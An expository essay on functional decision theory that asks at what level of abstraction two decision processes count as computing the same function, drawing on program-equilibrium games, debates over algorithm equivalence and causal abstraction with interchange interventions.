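# Choosing the level of abstraction at which two decision processes count as identical

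## Why it matters whether two agents run the same decision function

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Under most theories, an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is how good things would be on average if the agent took that option. To evaluate an option, the agent has to imagine a world in which it takes that option, and the theories differ over which other facts should change in that world along with the choice.

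Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision process, the actual sequence of steps in a brain or machine that ends in a choice, as computing a decision function, which is an abstract mapping from decision problems to choices. An agent who follows FDT imagines this function giving a different output and supposes that the output changes in everything that computes the function. The agent therefore needs to know what else in the world computes it. Two processes can be the same under a coarse description and different under a finer one, so FDT's advice can depend on how finely someone chooses to describe them.

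### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect and cares only about her own payoff. The second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same beliefs, information and way of reasoning, and both know this. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff and the second is her copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
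|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), one of the two leading theories of rational choice, an agent holds fixed everything her physical act does not affect. Nothing she does in her room affects the other room, so she should treat the copy's choice as settled, though unknown to her. If she assigns probability p to the copy cooperating, cooperation is worth 3p to her and defection is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defection is worth 1 + p more for any value of p, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each receives 1.

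Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out the rival reasoning for a version of this dilemma with dollar prizes. Their agent asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. The copy is going through the same reasoning, so either both players cooperate and she gets 3, or both defect and she gets 1, and she therefore cooperates. She ignores the payoffs of 5 and 0 because either one would require the same function to give two different answers to the same problem. Evidential decision theory (EDT), the other leading theory, also favours cooperation here, because cooperating would be evidence that the copy cooperates too.

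### Subjunctive dependence

The copy's choice is tied to the agent's because both run the same decision function, even though neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, barring a fault such as a stray cosmic ray in the circuits, although no signal passes between the machines. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Supposing a different output for one system therefore means supposing it for both.

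Correlation between two systems does not show that one would have been different if the other had been. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Causation is a special case of this dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris display would have written something else if the display had been different. The two systems do not need a common history. Humans and aliens might discover arithmetic independently, and their adding machines would still agree.

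The formal difference between CDT and FDT is small. Both can represent the agent's picture of the world as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. Both evaluate an option by an intervention, which means setting one variable by hand, letting everything downstream follow, and leaving the rest alone. CDT chooses the a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a)),

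the expected payoff V when the agent sets her own physical act to a. FDT chooses the a that maximises

E(V | do(F = a)),

where F stands for the output of her decision function on the problem in front of her.

In the dilemma against a copy, the model has one arrow from F to the agent's act and another from F to the copy's act. Without the second arrow, setting F changes only the agent's own act, so the comparison goes back to 3p against 1 + 4p and FDT recommends defection. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the general rule that FDT behaves just like CDT when the agent's act is the only variable that depends on her decision function. FDT's advice therefore differs from CDT's only because of the extra arrows from F to other variables. In the case of a copy, the extra arrow represents the judgement that something else computes F.

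Setting F by hand is also odd because what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If F returns "cooperate" on some input, there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" on that input. FDT still has the agent compare both outputs, so she must reason from a mathematical falsehood, a supposition that philosophers call a counterpossible.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the falsehood appears only if "the agent's decision function" names one particular function. If the phrase means "whichever function the agent happens to run", the supposition is an ordinary one, since she might have run another. Kocurek thinks this looser reading fits most people, who do not know what function they run, while an artificial agent with access to its own source code may need the strict one. But on the looser reading, an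 agent who supposes she had run a different function can infer something about the other room only if the copy would have run that function too. Yudkowsky and Soares notice a similar problem in a variant of their theory in which the agent imagines swapping one function for another. If someone has predicted her choice, she must still imagine the prediction changing to match.

### Predictors

Many cases in this literature replace the copy with a predictor. The standard one is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already set up the boxes and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that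 box.

CDT recommends taking both boxes because the contents are fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. An agent who follows FDT treats the prediction as depending on her decision function's output. If the output is to take one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and she expects $990,000. If the output is to take both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only the opaque box.

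Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predictor as having an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function, so the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind, even though the predictor is not a copy of the agent. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) extend the relation to an imagined case in which Death has no insight into how anybody thinks and finds his victims by looking them up in a reliable appointment book. They hold that the entry in the book still depends on the victim's decision function.

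Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor for Newcomb's problem who goes by eye colour alone. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the agent has blue eyes. The predictor will be right about nearly everyone like her, but the prediction does not depend on her decision function, so functional decision theory (FDT) tells her to take both boxes. A predictor's accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a prediction depends on the agent's function. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a note that FDT needs a more general theory of when predictions depend on the agent's function, and say that the agent's conditional probabilities supply part of the answer.

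### What "the same" leaves out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, briefly summarized FDT on its website in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017): one should choose the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". An exact copy of an agent clearly counts as an instance. But exact copies are rare, at least among people, and the theory's founders plainly want it to apply to more than exact copies.

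In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all choose to vote. If the ten know that they all follow FDT, she should vote, because the others will reason symmetrically. In another example, a person hates exercise but wants to be fit. If there are "no relevant differences" between this week's decision about the gym and next week's, she should assume that she will go next week if she goes now. The ten voters have different brains, and by next week the person will have new memories and may have a sore knee, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat these differences as irrelevant. Levinstein and Soares also allow for differences when they write that the twin in the prisoner's dilemma runs "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm.

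A level of abstraction is a choice of which details to keep and which to ignore when describing a process. People make such choices constantly, such as when they use a calculator. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay defending a variant of FDT, points out that every way of typing "2+2=" counts as the same input, even sitting on the calculator, and that every "4" on the display counts as the same output, even though the atoms in the screen keep shifting. At this level, a pocket calculator and a phone app do the same thing. An engineer who traces the current through their circuits would also be right to describe them as two very different machines.

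The choice of description matters little for calculators, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can change FDT's recommendation, and so the payoffs, even though the players stay the same. Suppose the other player is not an exact copy of the agent but would make the same choice in every such problem by different steps. The agent might compare outcomes one at a time, while the other player applies a rule she worked out years ago. If we describe them only by which problem goes in and which choice comes out, they run the same function. The model then includes an arrow from F to the other player's act, and FDT recommends cooperation, since mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. If running the same function also requires the same steps, the model has no such arrow, and FDT recommends defection.

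I doubt that the word "function" does much to settle this in favour of the coarser description, although mathematicians count two functions as identical when they return the same output for every input.

The founding papers refer to algorithms, procedures and courses of reasoning as readily as to functions, and the first three terms suggest a series of steps. Kocurek represents a decision algorithm by its inputs and outputs, but notes that some purposes may require a finer notion on which several algorithms share the same input-output pairs. Even if only inputs and outputs matter, somebody has to decide what counts as the same input. The agent asks "what should I do in this room?" and the other player asks "what should I do in that one?", and these are the same problem only if we ignore which room is which.

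Insisting on exact sameness doesn't help much either. Game theorists have studied players who submit programs that can read each other's source code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recounts that cooperation in the early work depended on the programs having identical code. A trivial edit to one program could then end the cooperation, and later researchers tried to fix this. The opposite error is also harmful. An agent who cooperates because she wrongly believes that the other player must match her gets 0 when the other player defects.

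### What the founding papers leave open

The FDT formula assumes that the agent already has a graph that correctly shows how a change in her function's output would change everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they do not know how to construct such a graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal models they borrow, had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They also stay neutral on what computations are.

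Their defence is that people manage anyway. Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictions, and ordinary people often notice when someone is predicting them. But reasoning from a false supposition, as the mathematicians do, is a different skill from knowing where the supposition applies. Someone who could work out perfectly what would follow if 6288 + 1048 came to 3159 would still have to find out which machines in the room were adding. People's ability to notice predictors is more relevant, but noticing one in a familiar situation doesn't give them a rule for the hard cases.

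Levinstein and Soares list two separate gaps in FDT. It lacks a full theory of counterpossibles, and it lacks a theory of "functional similarity" to cover, for example, a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent. They reply that in all the problems they discuss it is clear what depends on what. One of their own cases casts some doubt on that reply. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. It is not obvious whether her being a psychopath depends on her decision function, and Levinstein and Soares grant that there are several ways to model the case. They define psychopathy by what a person would do in various circumstances, which makes it depend on the function, so the agent does not press the button. In a note they mention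 another model, in which psychopathy partly controls her behaviour directly, bypassing her reasoning. Choosing between the two models requires a view about what psychopathy is, which FDT does not supply.

Among critics of functional decision theory (FDT), Kocurek observes that little is said about what it means for an agent to use a decision algorithm, and MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there may be no fact of the matter about whether two systems run the same one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends FDT but begins by admitting that its founders' version relies on "an undefined notion of algorithmic identity".

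## The levels at which two decision processes can agree

Two decision processes can share their physical states, their program text, their algorithm, their choices on all problems, their choices on one class of problems, or only their choice on the problem at hand. The list runs from the finest level of abstraction to the coarsest. Processes that agree at one level usually agree at every coarser level but may differ at a finer one.

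### From physical states to a single choice

At the finest level, two processes go through the same physical states, so every neuron or transistor in one does what its counterpart does in the other. They differ only in location. Hardly anything outside thought experiments meets this standard, since even a laptop that repeats a calculation may be warmer the second time.

Two processes share a program text if they run the same code, character for character. An old laptop and a new server can do this even though their circuits go through different states. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* counts such machines as computing the same function as long as the hardware does not interfere, as it might if a number is too large for one machine to store. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, an essay on agents with identical source code, points out that even calling running code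 an "agent" is an abstraction, since the word leaves out the loops, function calls and arithmetic.

Game theorists have used program text as a test of sameness in games between programs that read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) still uses it as a basic example of how readable code can sustain cooperation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one player switched to any other program, the opponent's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

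Adding a comment, a note in the code that the machine skips, is enough to break an exact match between two programs' code, as Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, without comparing their code. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, because a theorem of logic guarantees that both will find their proofs if they can search far enough.

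Programs with different texts can run the same algorithm, meaning that they use the same method even if their comments, variable names or languages differ. Noson Yanofsky's *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives the example of two programs for mergesort, which puts a list in order by splitting it, sorting the parts and merging them. Quicksort uses a different method. It picks one item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and then sorts each side the same way.

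Mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms that return the same sorted list for every input. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* calls this functional equivalence and distinguishes it from stricter relations that also compare the history of the computation. Two players would be functionally equivalent if one worked out every answer and the other looked them up in a complete table of the first player's answers.

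Differences in method can be measurable even when the outputs barely differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built neural networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They used six methods, four that start by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They then scored the similarity of the networks' internal states from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting methods and duplicate-finding methods.

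Two decision processes can also agree on just one class of problems. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the example of two negotiators from the same culture who respond alike to a very low offer and perhaps to nothing else.

The coarsest level requires only the same choice on the problem at hand. Two more programs from Barasz and colleagues, CooperateBot and PrudentBot, agree at this level when their opponent is FairBot, since both cooperate with it. CooperateBot always cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent is CooperateBot, PrudentBot defects and CooperateBot cooperates, so the two programs differ on another prisoner's dilemma. Agreement at this level can easily happen by chance. Two players who each toss a coin may both see heads, even though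 neither coin depends on the other.

The levels do not nest perfectly, because two processes can use the same algorithm and still produce different outputs. For example, a program that sorts numbers in ascending order and one that sorts them in descending order arguably run the same algorithm. Likewise, two people may weigh their options by the same method and choose differently because they want different things. *Cheating Death in Damascus* deals with this by treating an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", meaning her degrees of belief and her preferences.

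### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, including 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Ann weighs the outcomes by calculation. Ben follows a stored rule to cooperate in symmetric games, where both players face the same options and payoffs. Suppose they make the same choices in symmetric games but often differ in others. Ann follows FDT and knows how Ben decides.

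If "the same function" means the same program, Ben does not run Ann's function. Ann therefore holds his choice fixed at cooperation and compares a payoff of 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, so she should defect under FDT.

If running the same function means making the same choices on symmetric games, Ben runs Ann's function. When she imagines a different output, she imagines it for both of them, so she compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. Under FDT, she therefore cooperates.

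Ann, Ben and the payoffs are the same in both calculations. The advice changes when the description becomes coarse enough to ignore the games in which Ann and Ben choose differently. At any finer level Ann should defect, even if two processes count as identical whenever they make the same choices on all problems.

Ann cannot settle the matter just by checking whether the coarser description is true. It covers the game she is now playing, so if she defects, she and Ben no longer make the same choices on symmetric games, and the description is false. The example leaves open what rule Ann should use to pick the level.

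She might try to hedge. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* has an agent weight each possible match between herself and something else by the probability that the match is real. Let q be Ann's probability that Ben's choice moves with hers, and suppose that he otherwise cooperates regardless. Cooperation then pays 3 either way, while defection pays

1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperation is better when q is more than one half. Because Ann already knows Ben's rule, q would have to measure her doubt about which description counts, and watching Ben for longer would not reduce that doubt.

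The finer description has some merit. Ben's rule ignores who his opponent is, so in symmetric games he behaves just like CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues think that an agent wastes utility by cooperating with CooperateBot, and they designed PrudentBot partly to avoid this.

A defender of the coarser description could ask where Ben got his rule. If he once worked through Ann's calculation and stored the result, his rule is a record of that calculation. If he learned the rule from his parents, who just liked the sound of it, its connection to Ann's reasoning is much weaker. "The same choices on symmetric games" describes Ben equally well in both cases, so it leaves out a difference that Ann may care about.

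### Why "the same algorithm" has no exact definition

When people say that two players "reason the same way", they seem to mean that the players use the same algorithm. This level would be an attractive compromise for FDT, since it ignores comments in the code but still distinguishes a calculation from a lookup table. To use it, though, an agent needs to know when two algorithms are the same.

The logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, though he called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no satisfactory definition exists. Shore wanted an equivalence relation on programs, which would sort them into non-overlapping groups, one for each algorithm. Such a relation has to be transitive, which means that if A is the same as B and B is the same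 as C, then A is the same as C.

Blass and colleagues begin with cases where competent people can disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting with 48 and 18, it produces 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The usual modern version replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. It goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops because 6 divides 12 exactly. Another version replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this version goes straight to 18 and 6.

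Someone could reasonably call these different algorithms, because they go through different numbers and a child who can subtract but not divide could carry out only the subtraction version. Yet people call all of them Euclid's algorithm, and use the same name for a version that works on polynomials. The difference can also depend on the machine. On a simple machine that writes 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the subtraction and division versions may become the same program.

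It is also unclear whether two programs use the same algorithm if they do the same calculations but format the results differently, and the formatting takes a lot of work. It is equally unclear whether quicksort is the same algorithm when it chooses its dividing item at random as when it takes the median of three. Blass and colleagues add that if one person invents an algorithm and another modifies it, the inventor is more likely than the other person to say that nothing has changed.

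They consider purpose a more important source of variation than differences of opinion. Suppose a programmer wants to apply one procedure to a text and then a second procedure to the result. She can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes up memory, or recompute each character when the second procedure needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. These are two algorithms if memory is scarce, but the difference is an implementation detail if she has plenty of time and memory. A mathematician who cites the algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea behind it. Gurevich, one of the three, had already taken a similar view in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Gurevich and Huggins, 1998).

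Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be an equivalence relation, because small changes can add up. Blass describes how he alphabetizes his students' exam papers. With 40 papers, he would make eight stacks of five, sort each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merge the stacks in pairs until one was left. With one paper per stack, this would be mergesort, and with all 40 in one stack, it would be insertion sort. A small change in stack size hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, but enough of them turn mergesort into insertion sort. If each change preserves sameness, then by transitivity the two are the same algorithm, which many people would deny.

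The example most relevant to Ann and Ben is a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions in six rows. One program asks the top question, uses each answer to pick the next question, and reaches a result after six questions, much as Ann works through a problem. Another looks up all 63 answers first and then finds the result in an enormous table, much as Ben reads off his rule. Both belong to a series of programs that look up the first k answers in advance and work through the rest one by one. The first program has k = 1 and the second has k = 63.

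Suppose FDT ties Ann to another player only if they run the same algorithm, and each program in the series stands for a possible opponent who cooperates. Against the opponent at k = 1, who uses the same method as she does, Ann compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Against the opponent at k = 63, she compares 5 with 3 and defects. Somewhere in between, looking up one more question in advance must reverse FDT's advice, although no single step looks important enough to do so.

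### Attempts to define it anyway

Some researchers still propose definitions. Bergstra and Middelburg, in *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014), define an equivalence relation for a restricted class of programs, which turn a fixed number of bits into another fixed number. They say that it captures the intuitive notion "to a reasonable degree". They also give the computer scientist Robin Milner's name to the hypothesis that a suitable relation exists. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, builds a relation from a list of changes that should not make two programs count as different, such as trivial rearrangements. He accepts that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision".

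A different approach is to measure how far apart two programs are. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers rewriting rules that never change what a program computes. A rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description. A chain of rules that turns one program into another is as complex as its most complex rule, and the distance between the two programs is the complexity of the least complex chain.

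Doubrovinski anticipates the objection that a series of small edits could replace one program with a completely different one. If a program has an active half and a dormant half, someone could copy the other program into the dormant half one character at a time, then flip a switch to make that half active. But flipping the switch is safe only when both halves compute the same function, and the rule that flips it has to be safe for every program it might be applied to. The rule therefore has to include information about the particular programs it can switch between, which makes it long.

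This measure blocks the trick with the switch, but it does not support the intuition about sorting exam papers. One short rule, "if this is the exam-sorting program, make the starting stacks slightly larger", is enough for every step from mergesort to insertion sort. Since the distance depends on the longest rule and not on the number of steps, mergesort and insertion sort come out close together. Someone also has to decide how far apart two programs can be and still count as the same. Blass and colleagues foresaw this difficulty, and they quote the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, who said that nobody can identify the best way to cluster data without specifying the decision the clustering is meant to serve.

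### Sameness for the purpose of choosing

The argument of Blass and colleagues may be less of a problem for FDT than it first appears. They do not deny that two programs can be the same for a given purpose, and an agent who follows FDT has a fairly definite purpose, which is to predict what others will do and choose well in light of it. Much of what interests a programmer, such as memory use, will usually be irrelevant to that purpose.

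Prediction is a reason to use the coarser levels. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the decision she expects, not to how the agent reaches it. Such a predictor could use a table of the agent's answers instead of the agent's calculation and still fill the boxes the same way.

These levels also avoid the puzzle about chains. Once we fix the class of problems and which inputs and outputs count as the same, exact agreement in choices is an equivalence relation. So if A and B make exactly the same choices, and B and C do too, then A and C also make the same choices.

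Unlike exact agreement, approximate agreement is not transitive. If A and B disagree on 1% of problems, and B and C disagree on 1%, then A and C may disagree on up to 2%. After 50 such steps, the first and last processes could disagree on half of all problems. FDT is meant to cover imperfect predictors and near-copies, so it cannot rely on exact agreement alone.

Agents also cannot avoid choosing a level by asking whether two processes match at *some* level, because that test is too easy to pass. Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks that give the same outputs on a task will pass it. Each network has a simplified description that keeps only its inputs and outputs, and these two descriptions are identical. If any level will do, having the same algorithm means only having the same outputs. Sun and Toneva conclude that a useful comparison of methods has to fix the level first.

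Choosing may also require more information than predicting does. Ann can predict Ben at any level, because she knows his rule and knows that it leads him to cooperate. To choose, she needs to know whether he would still have cooperated if she had defected. She can't learn this from a list of their actual choices, however long, because the list doesn't show how either of them would have responded if something had been different.

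## Causal abstraction: when a simple description fits a detailed computation

From a causal model of how Ben decides, Ann could learn things that his list of past choices leaves out. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one. The simple model must correctly predict both what happens on an ordinary run and what would happen if someone altered a step.

### Models, interventions and alignment maps

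*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit as an example of a causal model. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ. The same rule, which engineers call XNOR, determines B2 from A3 and A4, and the output C from B1 and B2. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0.

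Suppose we intervene on this run by holding B2 at 1. B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, and C changes to 1 because B1 and B2 now match. The inputs and B1 don't change.

Comparing two models of the same system requires an alignment map, which translates states of the detailed, low-level model into values of the simpler, high-level one. For a gas, the map might take the motions of all the molecules and return the temperature and pressure.

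Some summaries make bad high-level variables. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once thought important for predicting heart disease. Some experiments that changed patients' diets found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart.

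The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* concludes that a high-level variable is a good choice if its effect is the same however someone sets its value at the low level. Total cholesterol would be a good variable for modeling a disease that depended only on the total. Whether a variable is good therefore depends on which effects the model is supposed to cover.

### Exact transformation

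Rubenstein and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. If i is an intervention on L, then L_i is the model after that intervention, and Run(L_i) is the full set of values it produces. The alignment map τ translates those values into values for H. A second map, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In a version without probabilities, which Geiger, Harding and Icard use, H is an exact transformation of L if

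τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. The original definition compares probability distributions instead of single outcomes.

The equation describes two ways to get the same answer. To predict what heating does to a gas, a physicist could change the motions of all the molecules, follow them, and calculate the final temperature and pressure. She could also make the corresponding change in a model that contains only temperature and pressure, and run that model. If the high-level model is an exact transformation of the molecular one, both methods give the same result, so she can ignore the molecules.

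Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that the high-level model includes only changes someone could make. The translation must also preserve order, so adding a step to a low-level intervention cannot contradict the high-level translation of the earlier steps. Suppose a high-level variable Y is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 starts at 1. Setting X2 to 0 makes Y equal 1. Then setting X1 to 0 as well leaves X2 at 0 but makes Y equal 0. If ω translates these interventions as "set Y to 1" and "set Y to 0", then in the high-level model, the second step wrongly appears to undo the first.

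Under this definition, two completely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show this by fixing the circumstances of each model and allowing no interventions except doing nothing. An alignment map can then send every state of one model to the state that the other happens to be in.

Another of their examples is close to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Two variables, X1 and X2, can each be 0 or 1. In one model, X2 copies X1, and the only allowed interventions set X1. In the other, X1 and X2 are unconnected, but the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Each model is again an exact transformation of the other. If nobody may change one variable alone, a real connection between the two looks the same as a rule that they must change together. Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision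 theory (FDT) disagree about whether to imagine one player's act changing alone, so a test that cannot separate these models is of little use in deciding between the theories.

Beckers and Halpern say the problem arises because ω can be chosen separately from τ. In their example, τ leaves every value unchanged, so "set X1" should translate as "set X1", but ω translates it as "set both". They therefore let τ determine ω. They also require τ to map at least one state of L to each state of the high-level model H. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts this stricter notion because exact transformation is "arguably too flexible".

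### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. A separate rule for each group translates the values of its variables into a value of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may be left out. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under the maps that these groups and rules produce.

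In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that may run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals and the exact count with a variable for which side won. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes that group's total, so this intervention has a high-level counterpart. Setting one person's vote has no counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 votes.

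Some sensible summaries are not constructive abstractions. An object's kinetic energy depends on its mass and velocity, and its potential energy depends on its mass and height. Because both depend on mass, the low-level variables cannot be divided into a separate group for each energy, as a constructive abstraction requires. Beckers and Halpern still accept a model with only the two energies under a weaker notion of abstraction, provided that every intervention sets velocity, height and mass together.

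Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that three operations are enough to build the alignment for a constructive abstraction: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They illustrate merging values with a philosopher's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because a target is crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A model of this bird can merge all shades of red into one value.

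The matching circuit is a constructive abstraction of a 13-variable neural network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand. B1 corresponds to two hidden units whose values are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, and B2 corresponds to another two. The network also has a row of four units that correspond to nothing in the circuit. Someone who knows only the circuit can still predict the network's output after a change to either pair of hidden units.

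### Recoding before grouping

Grouping can fail when a single variable mixes several values. Geiger and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Between the inputs and the output, it has two variables that hold the inputs as coordinates on axes rotated by 20 degrees, so each variable depends on both inputs. Rotating the axes back produces two new variables, each of which holds one input.

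This kind of recoding is called a translation. It is one-to-one, so it loses no information. A high-level model is an abstraction under translation of a low-level model if we can translate the low-level variables and then group them to get a constructive abstraction.

Networks that learn from examples often need this extra step. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that learned the task the matching circuit performs, with pairs of objects in place of 0s and 1s. Researchers could not find groups of its neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2, but the circuit fitted after they rotated the space of values that a set of neurons could take. A rotation is a modest recoding, and it would be strange to say the network used a different method just because its axes pointed in other directions.

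Other recodings are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that always gives the same output as the matching circuit but computes it differently. Its variable D1 records whether A1 and A2 match. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No variable in this shortcut circuit records whether A3 and A4 match, and D1 has no effect on the output.

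A recoding can still turn the shortcut circuit into the matching circuit. It treats D1 as B1 and defines B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 agree and 0 otherwise. For inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is correctly 0. The recoding becomes awkward when someone wants to set B1 to 0, which takes one change in the matching circuit but two in the shortcut circuit. Setting D1 to 0 alone would leave the output unchanged, so she also has to replace the rule for D2 with one that makes D2 equal 1 only when A3 and A4 differ.

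Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that the shortcut circuit implements the matching circuit in a minimal sense, because the recoding correctly shows how to control it. They also think that if someone used the shortcut, saying she had compared the two pairs would be a poor explanation of her success at the task. The verdict depends heavily on which recodings we allow, because without limits nearly any algorithm fits nearly any network.

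### Three programs that make the same choice

Suppose an agent in a symmetric game expects the other player to choose as she does. She then only needs to compare R, the payoff to each player if both cooperate, with P, the payoff to each if both defect. Assume R and P are never equal. The high-level model of her decision has an intermediate variable B, which is true if R is larger than P and false otherwise. She cooperates if B is true and defects if it is false.

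Three programs could make this choice:

- The subtracting program calculates R minus P and cooperates if the answer is positive.
- The sorting program puts the two labelled payoffs in order, largest first, and cooperates if R heads the list.
- The table program looks up R and P in a complete table of actions and takes the action it finds there.

All three take the same action for every pair of payoffs, so we can't distinguish them by their choices alone. We can distinguish them with an interchange intervention, in which we run a program on one input, replace an intermediate value with its value from a run on another input, and let the program finish. If B correctly describes the program's intermediate step, the program should then do what the high-level model does after the same replacement.

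We can take a run where R = 3 and P = 1 and replace its intermediate value with the one from a run where R = 1 and P = 3.

| | Action before the swap | Value from the other run | Action after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model | Cooperate | B is false | Defect |
| Subtracting program | Cooperate | −2 | Defect |
| Sorting program | Cooperate | P (3), then R (1) | Defect |
| Table program | Cooperate | None to swap | No test possible |

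The subtracting and sorting programs now defect even though the payoffs they received still favour cooperation. Each acts on a value that represents whether mutual cooperation is better, and changing that value changes the action as the high-level model predicts. B passes the test that total cholesterol failed, because differences of −2 and −7 both count as "B is false" and the subtracting program defects in either case. The table program has the same output as the high-level model, but it goes straight from the payoffs to the action, with no step that corresponds to B.

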